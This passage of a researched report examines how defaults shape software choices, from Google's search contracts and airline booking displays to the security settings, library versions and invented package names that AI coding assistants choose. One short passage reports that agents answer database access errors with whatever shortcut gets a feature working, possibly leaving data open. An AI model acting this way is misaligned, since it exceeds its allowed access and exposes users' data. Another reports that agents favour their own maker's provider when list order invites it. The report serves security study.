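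Google paid these partners $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs combined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. About half of all US searches went through the browsers and devices that the contracts covered. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded, where Google is also the default.

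Google's internal estimates help explain the price it paid to be the default search engine. In 2020 it projected that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads if Apple replaced it as the default. It had earlier estimated that it would win back 30% of lost searches on Apple's mobile devices and 70% on Macs. Changing the setting is harder on a small screen, so the same default can have a much stronger effect on a phone than on a computer.

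A product's share where it is the default doesn't show how much of that share the default caused. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser and handles about 80% of searches there. But Google handles about 80% of searches across all Windows computers. Most of those searches now go through Chrome, which people have to install themselves, though Google's share was already about 80% when Chrome launched. People who strongly prefer Google tend to leave Edge, so those who stay probably already minded Bing less. The court thought loyalty to Microsoft explained some, but not all, of Bing's share in Edge.

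The effect on new companies is also hard to isolate. Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, built its own index of the web but closed within four years. A founder told the court that Neeva failed because it couldn't get a place in the major browsers. But Neeva also relied on subscriptions while its main rivals were free, which probably contributed to its failure.

### The remedies and the appeals

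In September 2025, the same judge set the remedies in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025). He barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant or its Gemini chatbot app, and from making payments conditional on a partner keeping its products in place for more than a year. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors and sell them search results while they build their own systems.

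Google may still pay to be the default. Mehta accepted that the payments encourage partners to stay with Google, but feared that a ban would hurt phone makers and small browser companies. He thought most partners would probably keep Google anyway because it was the best search engine, giving Google the same placement for free. He also refused to make Google sell Chrome or show users a choice of search engines.

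Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026 and asked for the ruling to be paused (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). It argues that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, chose Google because it gave their users the best experience (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The U.S. Department of Justice wants the appeals court to reconsider the payment ban but has dropped its demand that Google sell Chrome. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies.

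### Why people stayed with Google

Google's argument depends on whether people use it because they prefer it or because it was already there. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this with 1,461 people in the United States, about 96% of whom mainly used Google. A browser extension recorded their searches on desktop and laptop computers for two months in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to different treatments, including these three:

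| Treatment | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, then gave no further instructions | 40% |

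Almost everyone in the active-choice group kept Google, so few were using it against their wishes. People in the paid trial were given the same choice after two weeks with Bing, and many more of them picked Bing, which they now rated higher. Google users had expected very little of Bing. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of its results, people rated their relevance about as low as they had before trying Bing.

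The difference between 22% and 40% is partly due to inattention, because nobody asked the default-change group to choose again. But more people had also accepted that group's two-day offer. Among those who switched, the gap was smaller, with 46% of the default-change group and 35% of the paid-trial group still using Bing near the end. When the researchers asked people in the default-change group why they had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep Bing.

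Habit is harder to separate from preference. Of the people who stayed with Bing after the paid trial, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. They could give both answers, and the researchers model both as a rise in how good Bing seems to the user.

The model also shows why asking people to choose made so little difference. If switching itself costs nothing, then

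alternative's share = (1 − φ) × S

Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default search engine. If half of the other 66% prefer the alternative, its share is 33%, and making everyone choose would add 17 percentage points. If only 3% of them prefer it, its share is about 2%, and making everyone choose would add about one point. Google users are close to the second case, because few of them want Bing before they have tried it.

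In the study's simulations, Bing's share of the desktop market rises from 11% to 24% if all users know how good both search engines are and choose for themselves. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, so most of its lead reflects real preference. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points to its share but leave consumers worse off by an estimated $73 each per year, because many would stay with a search engine they liked less. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later works better in the model, lowering Google's share by 15 points and leaving consumers about as well off as before.

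These simulations support Mehta's decision not to require choice screens, which add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. They give less support to his data-sharing remedy. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise the click-through rate on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they call this part of their analysis speculative.

The experiment did not cover phones, where defaults seem stronger, and paid survey takers may be more willing than most people to switch for $10. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

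### Airlines that ranked their own flights first

Airline reservation systems steered people by the order in which they listed flights. In the early 1980s, most US travel agents booked flights on terminals leased from airlines. American Airlines owned the largest system, Sabre, and United owned its main rival, Apollo. An agent entered a route and a time, and the system ranked the available flights and showed a few on each screen. The owners could move their own flights up by changing the ranking formula's weights for departure times, connections and other features.

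A study by American Airlines found that travel agents booked the flight on the first line more than half the time and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time. These figures show why a high position was valuable, but not how many bookings changed because of biased rankings. Even under a fair formula, agents might often have booked the first flight because it was the best one for the traveller.

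New York Air, a low-cost airline, provides more direct evidence. In 1981 it began flying between New York and Detroit in competition with American, and its flights soon dropped to the bottom of Sabre's display. Bookings collapsed, and the airline went from eight flights a day on the route to none. The display may not have been the only cause, because a strike by air traffic controllers disrupted the whole industry that year, and the case covers only one route.

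American Airlines' intent is clearer than the size of the effect. Its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that the airline built its Sabre reservation system for the market share gained by favouring its own flights.

In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, barred airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights in the main display. The systems had to apply the same ranking criteria to every airline, and their owners could no longer charge some airlines higher booking fees than others for the same service.

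The rules did not stop airlines from owning the reservation systems, and agents kept booking a disproportionate number of flights with the airline that owned their system. People in the industry called this the halo effect. Some of it may have had nothing to do with the software, because agencies often leased the system of the airline that was already strongest in their city, and airlines paid bonuses to agencies that sent them more business. The US government let the rules expire in 2004, after the airlines had sold their stakes in the main systems and travellers had begun to book online.

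### Insecure code that spread by copying

A default can spread without an owner promoting it. Before coding assistants, programmers often copied short pieces of code from answers on Stack Overflow. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer and colleagues collected security-related code from the site, used a classifier to label it secure or insecure, and searched 1.3 million Android apps for matches.

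"Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?" examined 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Of the apps with such code, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet. These made up about 15% of all the apps examined, or nearly 200,000.

The study is strong evidence that the same mistakes were widespread, but weaker evidence that Stack Overflow caused them. A match doesn't prove that the app's developer copied the answer. The developer and the person who answered may have used the same tutorial, or the code may have been part of a library the app uses. Some of the insecure code may also never run.

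### A weak encryption default

*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele et al., 2013) shows the effect of a default more clearly. Android developers could request a standard encryption method, such as AES, without specifying how to apply it to data longer than one block. The library then used ECB mode, which encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of data produce identical encrypted blocks. The outlines of solid-coloured areas in a picture, for example, can remain visible after encryption.

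Egele and colleagues analysed 11,748 apps that used Android's encryption functions. Of these, 5,656 (48%) used ECB mode because the developer did not specify a mode. In 2,000 (17%), the developer explicitly specified ECB. Some apps may be in both groups, but the default clearly accounted for more of the problem than deliberate choice.

This is unusually good evidence about a default, because the code shows whether the developer chose a mode. The developers had little reason to prefer ECB, and choosing another mode takes only a small code change, so they most likely didn't know there was a decision to make.

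A better default would have prevented only some of the errors. Of the apps, 88% broke at least one of the six rules the researchers checked, and 31% used a fixed encryption key, which anyone who takes the app apart may be able to find.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

ECB was a poor default, but nobody has suggested that anyone chose it to help spies. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers used to make encryption keys, is more troubling. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, approved it in 2006 along with three alternatives.

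The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. These are points that one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. At each step the generator has a secret number s. In simplified form, it does two things:

- It calculates sQ and releases most of that point's first coordinate as the "random" output.
- It calculates sP and uses that point's first coordinate as the next secret number.

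Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

This gives the next secret number, and from it every later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each coordinate, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Without d, the calculation is infeasible. In 2007, the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly pointed out that whoever chose P and Q could have chosen them so as to know d. They did not claim that anyone had done so.

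The security company RSA used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG as the default in its BSAFE encryption toolkit from 2004 until 2013. That September, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA efforts to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the generator, and RSA told its customers to stop. In December, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the deal, that RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made the generator BSAFE's default.

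RSA denied entering into any contract with the intention of weakening its products. It said it chose the generator when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and that customers could always select another. The statement did not directly address whether RSA had received the $10 million.

The mathematical weakness and RSA's use of the generator as a default are well established. The claim about the payment rests on Reuters' sources, and there is no public proof that the NSA knows d or that RSA knew of a back door in 2004. But the weakness could be exploited in practice. In a 2014 study of Dual_EC_DRBG in web encryption, Checkoway and colleagues replaced Q with a point for which they knew the secret number. It then took them only seconds to break connections made with one version of BSAFE.

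A back door can also serve someone other than its designer. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper reported finding unauthorised code in its firewall software. Researchers discovered that someone had replaced the value of Q in Juniper's version of the generator, a change that would let anyone with the matching secret number read customers' encrypted traffic.

### Can a worse technology stay in place for good?

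BSAFE's default lasted nine years but ended soon after the risk became widely known. Economists disagree about whether an inferior standard can survive when people know of a better one. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that early accidents had made QWERTY the lasting standard for keyboards. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists switched to the rival Dvorak layout and became so much faster that their retraining paid for itself within about ten days of full-time work.

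Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* in 1990. They found serious flaws in the Navy's comparison and evidence that August Dvorak, who held the patent on the rival keyboard, had been involved in the tests. A 1956 government study, which also gave QWERTY typists extra training, had found no advantage in switching to Dvorak. They also argued that if switching really paid for itself in ten days, employers could have made money by retraining their own typists.

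Liebowitz and Margolis are more convincing than David about keyboards, because his case depends on Dvorak being much better than QWERTY, and the evidence for that is poor. That doesn't refute his broader idea that early events can decide which of several good options wins. Their argument about profit also assumes that people know about better options. The developers who left their apps on ECB could have changed it in minutes, so the difficulty of switching didn't lock them in.

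### Which lessons apply to coding assistants?

Coding assistants differ most from these cases in how much work it takes to switch. A typist had to relearn a skill, while an agent can replace one library with another across a whole program in a single session. A company may still have to move customer data, test the new system and get out of a contract. But for many libraries, the main obstacle to switching was rewriting code, and that is getting easier.

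Easier switching only helps people who consider switching. Allcott and colleagues estimated that changing search engines was a negligible burden, yet about a third of users never reconsidered their choice. A developer who doesn't know which database mode or random number generator an agent selected is in a similar position to the Android developers. The encryption cases are therefore a better guide to hidden security settings than the search case, which is more useful for visible choices such as a hosting company.

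List order may influence AI agents' choices, as it did travel agents' choices. In tests by Catal and colleagues, agents picked their own maker's provider much more often when it was listed first than when it was listed last. A company that controls the list could therefore influence the choice without changing the model.

Developers may learn less from trying an alternative when a coding agent does the work. Google users came to like Bing by using it themselves. When an agent sets up and operates a database, the developer may learn very little about it, and so may have no more reason to keep or replace it than before.

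Google's contracts also stopped its partners from setting a rival search engine as the default, but no comparable restriction stops a developer from naming a different tool in the request or in a project instruction file. An assistant's pick can also vary with the project, the wording of the request and the version of the model, whereas a browser's default is the same for everyone until the company changes it. This variation probably makes assistants' defaults less durable than Google's, except for tools such as Stripe and GitHub Actions that assistants pick almost every time.

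## How secure are the settings and versions that assistants choose?

A request to build a web application leaves dozens of security choices open, such as how to store passwords and how many failed login attempts to allow. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested how agents make these choices. In April 2026, they had Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) build the same application, in which users create jobs and attach data files. Each agent built it three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times with Next.js, for 12 sessions in total.

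Ong and Vikati used six prompts in sequence to request login, file uploads, search, an admin area, signed messages from an outside service, and settings for public release. The prompts described what each feature had to do but left the choice of security libraries and algorithms to the agent. The researchers then ran 33 exploit tests on each application, using scripts that attempt something the application should prevent and check the response. Twenty-five tests covered requirements in the prompts, and eight covered protections that nobody had requested.

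The table shows the share of the 25 requirement tests that each application passed.

| Agent | FastAPI, three runs | Next.js, three runs | Next.js average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96%, 96%, 96% | 60%, 92%, 68% | 73% |
| Codex | 92%, 92%, 92% | 56%, 88%, 80% | 75% |

The framework mattered more than the agent because FastAPI already provides some of the security code. It has a component that controls which other websites may call the application, and its companion libraries check incoming data and handle uploads. In Next.js the agents had to write this code themselves, and they often got it wrong. In two of its three Next.js sessions, Claude Code wrote an upload feature that accepted .exe files, though the prompt allowed only CSV and JSON files.

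Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap between the frameworks to six tests where FastAPI's components provided the protection. They attribute the rest to weaker code from the agents, but this explanation is less certain. All six Next.js applications also failed a functionality check, so some may have failed security tests because a feature was broken. Because the prompts built on each other, one early fault in the login code could cause several later failures.

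The difference between the agents' averages, 73% and 75%, may mean very little. On FastAPI, it comes from one test, which Ong and Vikati link to the way Codex stores passwords, although they also write that Codex's method is secure enough to pass. Three runs per combination are too few to separate averages this close, though they are enough to reveal a consistent habit, such as Claude Code's use of the password library bcrypt in every session.

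A framework's defaults can also weaken an application's security. FastAPI publishes a full description of an application's functions at a public address unless the developer turns this feature off. Both agents left it on when they prepared the application for release. The description shows attackers which functions they could target, though it doesn't give them access by itself.

### Protections that nobody requested

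The applications passed about 40% of the eight tests for unrequested protections. All 12 kept attackers from finding out which email addresses had accounts and blocked attempts to reach files outside the upload folder. But none limited repeated login attempts, and none sent any of the three security headers in the test, which give the browser instructions such as refusing to display the site inside another page. Only three rejected "a" as a password.

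DryRun Security, which sells a code scanner, found a similar problem with login limits. It had Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini each build a family health application and a game, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. Every project contained code to limit repeated requests, but no agent connected that code to the application.

DryRun also reports at least one vulnerability in 26 of the agents' 30 pull requests. The company used its own scanner and gains customers if that scanner finds faults that others miss. The choice of tool matters, because automated code scanners found nothing in any of Ong and Vikati's 12 applications, including one that failed 11 of the 25 requirement tests.

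Neither test had human developers build the same applications, so neither shows that agents are less careful than people. People make such mistakes too, including the encryption errors found in Android apps long before coding agents existed.

### Who may read the database?

An open database can expose every user's data at once, whereas an attacker exploiting a missing login limit still has to guess passwords. The risk is greatest when the browser connects directly to the database, as in many applications that use Supabase, a hosted database service. The browser sends a key that anyone can see, which is safe only if the database itself restricts what each user can read.

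Supabase's *Row Level Security* describes two checks. A grant determines whether a type of user, such as a visitor who hasn't logged in, may use a table at all. Row-level security then uses rules called policies to determine which rows that user may read or change. A policy works like a condition that the database adds to every query.

Suppose a table of private notes has three rows, one by Ana and two by Ben. Ana's browser sends this query:

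`select * from notes`

If a policy lets people read only their own notes, the database in effect runs this instead:

`select * from notes where owner = 'Ana'`

The database takes the name from Ana's login, so she can't get Ben's notes by rewriting the query. The next table shows how many notes Ana and a stranger would get under different settings. Except in the last row, both have a grant to read the notes table.

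| Setting | Ana, logged in | Stranger, not logged in |
|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | 3 | 3 |
| On, with no policy | 0 | 0 |
| On, any logged-in user may read | 3 | 0 |
| On, only the owner may read | 1 | 0 |
| No grant | Error | Error |

The third setting is the easiest to miss. A developer who tests the application with a single account sees the same notes under the third and fourth settings, because all the notes belong to that account.

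Supabase's default used to favour convenience by automatically giving everyone, including visitors who weren't logged in, full access to each new table in the standard part of the database. Only row-level security then protected the data. In a January review of its security work, Supabase (2026) wrote that it turns on row-level security by default for tables created in its web dashboard. For tables created with other tools, the project's owner had to set up a trigger to turn it on automatically. Coding agents often use those other tools, so their tables were more likely to lack the protection.

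Supabase has since changed the automatic grants. Supabase (2026) explained in April that people used to review each new table, but agents and scripts now create many tables that nobody checks. Since May 30, 2026, new tables in new projects stay closed until someone adds a grant. Supabase scheduled the same change for existing projects on October 30, but tables that already exist keep their old grants.

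Under the new default, a forgotten setting causes an error instead of a leak. This doesn't guarantee good policies, because the error message includes the command that grants access, and an agent could run it without adding rules that restrict access to rows. OpenSourceMalware's *Security Anti-Patterns Caused by AI Coding Tools*, a blog post from a malware-tracking service, describes agents that respond to access errors with whatever shortcut gets the feature working. The post relies on the service's experience and gives no measurements.

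### Lovable and Moltbook

Lovable is a service that builds web applications from descriptions in ordinary language. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that many of these applications left their Supabase databases open. In March 2025, Palmer and a colleague at Lovable's competitor Replit scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. They found 303 openly accessible addresses in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers and keys to other services.

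The true rate could be higher, because the scan covered only home pages and would have missed openings elsewhere. It could also be lower, because some of the data may have been public on purpose, and Palmer doesn't explain how the scan allowed for that. Showcase projects may also differ from Lovable's other projects.

Palmer and Lovable disagree about who was responsible. Palmer blames "default insufficient" row-level security policies in a separate technical summary, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). Lovable disputes the finding, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to the vulnerability record published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE (*CVE-2025-48757*, 2025).

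Both the platform's default and the builder's omission contributed. Supabase's automatic grants made new tables reachable, and the application's builder, in this case mostly Lovable's AI, failed to add adequate policies. A customer could have asked for stricter rules, but someone who can't read database code is unlikely to notice that they are missing.

Lovable added a security scan in April 2025. Palmer says it checked only whether a table had any policy, not whether the policy was right. A table whose policy lets every logged-in user read everyone's notes would therefore pass.

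A later Lovable incident came from an error in the company's own platform, so better database rules in customers' applications would not have prevented it. In February 2026 Lovable accidentally made the chats in public projects accessible again, as it admitted in a statement quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. OpenSourceMalware reports that the error also exposed source code.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same basic problem as the applications in Palmer's scan. Its founder said that AI had written all of its code. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its entire Supabase database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens for agents. Moltbook's web page contained a type of key that Supabase intends to be public, but Moltbook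 lacked the row-level security that makes such a key safe.

Moltbook's team fixed the exposure within about three hours of Wiz's first report. The fix took several rounds because each table needs its own access rules and the researchers kept finding more exposed tables. The researchers could still edit posts after the team had blocked access to the most sensitive data. Wiz sells security products, but it documented the exposure in detail, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

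Wiz doesn't say which assistant built Moltbook or how it created the tables, so it is unclear whether the assistant turned a protection off or used a method that never turned it on.

### Library versions with known flaws

An assistant may also choose which version of a library to use. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. When the researchers asked for a version number next to each library, 37% to 56% of the answers, depending on the model, involved at least one version with a publicly known flaw.

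These percentages overstate the risk from the models' choices. The researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, and they counted a flaw even if the program never used the affected part. When a model named no version, they filled in the newest release as of February 2026, which could have a known flaw. Version 6.0.1 of the web framework Django was the most common vulnerable entry, appearing 400 times across all ten models. That release is newer than nearly all the models' training data, so the researchers probably filled in most of those entries.

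When GPT-5.4 listed its libraries in a separate file, it named versions for only 6% of them, and 28% of its answers still counted as vulnerable. When it wrote version numbers next to the libraries, it named versions for 95% of them, and 46% of its answers counted as vulnerable. The difference suggests that GPT-5.4's own version choices added roughly 18 percentage points.

The evidence that different models choose the same old versions is stronger. For Requests, a library for communicating with websites, 75% of the version numbers the ten models gave were 2.31.0, which has known flaws. At least nine of the models used it. The typical version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended, probably because older versions appear in more code and documentation. Most of the flaws were already public by the time that data ended.

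Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version limits from an outside source substantially reduced the number of vulnerable versions they chose.

Agents that install software may do better, because they don't have to rely on remembered version numbers. In Ong and Vikati's 12 sessions, neither agent fixed its libraries to exact versions, and tools that check for vulnerable libraries didn't find any. But the newest release of a library can be malicious. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published two malicious versions.

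### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes generate instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. Anyone can register an unused name on npm or on PyPI, the main registry for Python, so an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

The newest measurements, revised in November, are in Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. An earlier study put the same questions to models from 2024 and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had a rate of 4.8%.

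The rates depend on the questions. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow and half from a language model, and every model tested invented more names when answering the second half. Churilov's first versions also gave higher rates, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong when a Python library's name in code differed from its name in the registry.

An attacker benefits most from invented package names that many users receive. Churilov found 2,282 invented names, including 104 that all five models produced, so switching to another company's model doesn't reliably avoid those 104. By his counts, they account for about 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). Each one is still rare, appearing on average about once in every 7,700 answers.

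Churilov asked each model each question only once, so his results show how much the models overlap, but not how often two people asking the same model the same question would get the same invented name.

Few of these names have led to known attacks. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov did not measure how many people installed any of these packages.

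A coding agent has some protection because it can correct a package name when the installation fails. But once an attacker has registered the incorrect name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no warning.

Checking that a package exists does not catch every wrong name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used 300 prompts, some designed to elicit wrong names, to test small models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the wrong names already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. Churilov's rates exclude such cases because he counted a name as invented only if nobody had registered it before the model answered.

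## When does relying on the same components make software less secure?

Before coding assistants began to choose components, security researchers had argued for more than twenty years about the dangers of software monoculture, in which one flaw affects many systems at once.

### The case for diversity

*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) compares computers with living populations. Genetic variety helps some members of a species survive a new disease, but software companies distribute huge numbers of identical copies, so an attacker who breaks into one copy can usually run the same script against the others. Observers noticed that the Morris worm, an early internet attack, could infect only a few types of machine.

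Forrest and colleagues accepted that uniform software is easier to debug and maintain, so they proposed varying only details that users never see. They altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes to larger blocks of memory. A known attack on a Linux printing program failed against the version built with this compiler because the attack relied on the exact distance between two places in memory. The program's speed hardly changed in their tests. They tried only one simple attack, but Microsoft later built a related idea into Windows.

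In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the argument to Windows, which then had more than 90% of the personal computer market. They distinguished between a backup and an alternative. A second identical server helps if the first one's disk fails, but a worm that can infect one can infect both. Only a different kind of system protects against that. A month before their report, the Blaster worm used a single Windows flaw to infect more than 1.4 million machines, according to *Risks of Monoculture*.

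Geer and colleagues also blamed lock-in. Microsoft had tied its applications so closely to Windows that customers found it hard to leave. The paper's publisher, a trade association, had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, so the paper's remedies deserve some caution. But the basic argument doesn't depend on Microsoft's conduct. Geer said in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that the remedies would suit any company able to dominate its market.

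### Where identical software helps

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that the usual warning is too simple. They had earlier held a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three types:

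| Type of attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of identical software |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A setting that an administrator or user got wrong | Safer, because experts can prepare one setup carefully |
| Technology | A design or programming error | Riskier, because every copy contains the error |
| Trust | One machine's trust in another | Safer, because a mixed network gives the attacker more ways in |

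Supabase's decision to close new tables by default is an example of the benefit in the first row.

The workshop report advised the Air Force to go ahead with its plan and add hidden variation of the kind Forrest and colleagues had proposed. Hidden variation works only some of the time, however, and when it does, it often turns a break-in into a crash. The report also notes that the technique did not cover interpreted languages, which usually include Python and JavaScript. Hidden variation therefore offers little protection against logical errors in the web libraries that coding assistants install.

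The advice also depends on how common each type of attack is. The workshop's experts believed that wrong settings caused most break-ins, but they had no data to confirm it.

Bruce Schneier, who helped write *CyberInsecurity*, later criticised its reasoning. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he points out that two computers with the same operating system can still have different firewalls, updates and antivirus programs. The Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and a team that knows one system well may protect it better than two systems it only half understands. Three years after *CyberInsecurity*, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) found that little had changed, because the savings from standardising still outweighed the security worries.

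Schneier also objects that a choice of two or three products provides very little diversity. A company that uses all of them can become less secure, since an attacker needs a flaw in only one.

### A thousand websites

The following example, with invented numbers, shows what diversity changes. Suppose 1,000 websites share one component, which has a 2% chance each year of a critical flaw. Assume for now that attackers exploit every such flaw. The average number of sites affected per year is

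0.02 × 1,000 = 20

In any single year, though, the number is either zero or 1,000.

Now split the sites equally over ten independent components, each with the same 2% risk. The average is still 20, because 10 × 0.02 × 100 = 20. But the chance that at least one component has a critical flaw is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Incidents become about nine times as frequent, and most of them affect 100 sites. The chance that incidents affect at least 200 sites in a year is 1.6%, and the chance that they affect all 1,000 is practically zero.

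If each affected site suffers the same loss whatever happens to the others, the two arrangements cause the same average loss. Splitting is better if simultaneous failures do extra damage, for example because there aren't enough specialists to repair 1,000 sites at once. Splitting is worse for a single company that runs all ten components on one network if a break-in through any of them exposes everything, because the company's yearly risk rises from 2% to 18%.

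However, the ten components may not be independent. If they all use the same library, and that library accounts for half of each component's risk, the chance that all 1,000 sites fail together is about 1%, so splitting the sites among the components halves that risk but doesn't remove it.

The components may also differ in quality. If extra reviewers reduce the popular component's risk to 0.5%, while the smaller ones stay at 2%, sharing reduces the average number of affected sites from 20 to 5. Whether that makes it safer depends on how much worse a large failure is. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of sites, so that losing 1,000 is 100 times as bad as losing 100. With ten components, the average of that square is

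100² × (10 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.2²) = 2,360

If all 1,000 systems share one component with yearly risk p, the expected harm is p × 1,000². This equals the expected harm from using separate components when p is about 0.24%, so the shared component would have to be more than eight times as reliable as the others to be the safer choice.

Attackers make sharing a component riskier because they gain more from a flaw that opens 1,000 sites than from one that opens 100. If they exploit 90% of the flaws in the popular component and 30% of those in the less popular ones, sharing triples the average number of affected sites from 6 to 18.

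| Assumption | Average affected, one component | Average affected, ten components | Chance of all 1,000, one component | Chance of all 1,000, ten components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 20 | 20 | 2% | Practically zero |
| Half the risk is common to all ten | 20 | 20 | 2% | 1% |
| The popular component has better review | 5 | 20 | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| Attackers prefer the popular component | 18 | 6 | 1.8% | Practically zero |

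Nobody has measured these quantities for the components that coding assistants choose, so we can't calculate which arrangement is safer in practice. But the arithmetic shows that counting the projects that use a library is not enough to measure the risk.

### What a popular component gets in return

Researchers can report a flaw in a widely used library to its maintainers. Once the maintainers fix it, the same new version works for everyone, and automated scanners can look for the old one. Hosting companies can block attacks on thousands of customers with one rule.

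Identical copies of a program can even help protect one another. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that many copies of the same program share the work of monitoring for attacks, with any copy that detects one warning the rest. Such warnings would be less useful among ten different programs, because an attack on one may have little bearing on the others.

Custom code lacks the support that maintained shared packages receive. Suppose a model writes separate login code for 1,000 projects and omits the same check each time. Because the projects share no package, a scanner that searches for vulnerable versions won't find the flaw, and each owner has to discover and fix it separately. The projects look diverse, but they can carry the same shared risk as if they all used one badly maintained component.

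Wang and colleagues, who studied AI-written code on GitHub, suggest that vulnerabilities can spread through "shared models rather than shared maintainers". An attacker may still need to adapt the method to each project, because the model won't write exactly the same code every time. How much this slows an attack depends on the flaw. For example, much the same password-guessing script works on any site that doesn't limit login attempts.

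### The React flaw of December 2025

React is a JavaScript library for building web pages, and React Server Components let part of a page's code run on the server. When a browser sends a request, React converts it into a call to a function on the server. In late 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson found that an attacker could, without logging in, send a request that made React run the attacker's code. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

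React's popularity did not lead to early detection of the flaw. React (2025) lists four vulnerable versions, so the flaw remained in three more releases after 19.0 before Davidson reported it. It also affected six frameworks and build tools that relied on the same React code, including Next.js and React Router. A developer who chose one of those two frameworks over the other to avoid a shared weakness could still have been exposed to this flaw.

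Davidson reported the flaw on November 29, and the React team had a fix by December 1. The team then worked with hosting companies to block attacks before publishing the fix on December 3. A small number of hosts could protect many sites this way, though the team told site owners not to rely on that protection.

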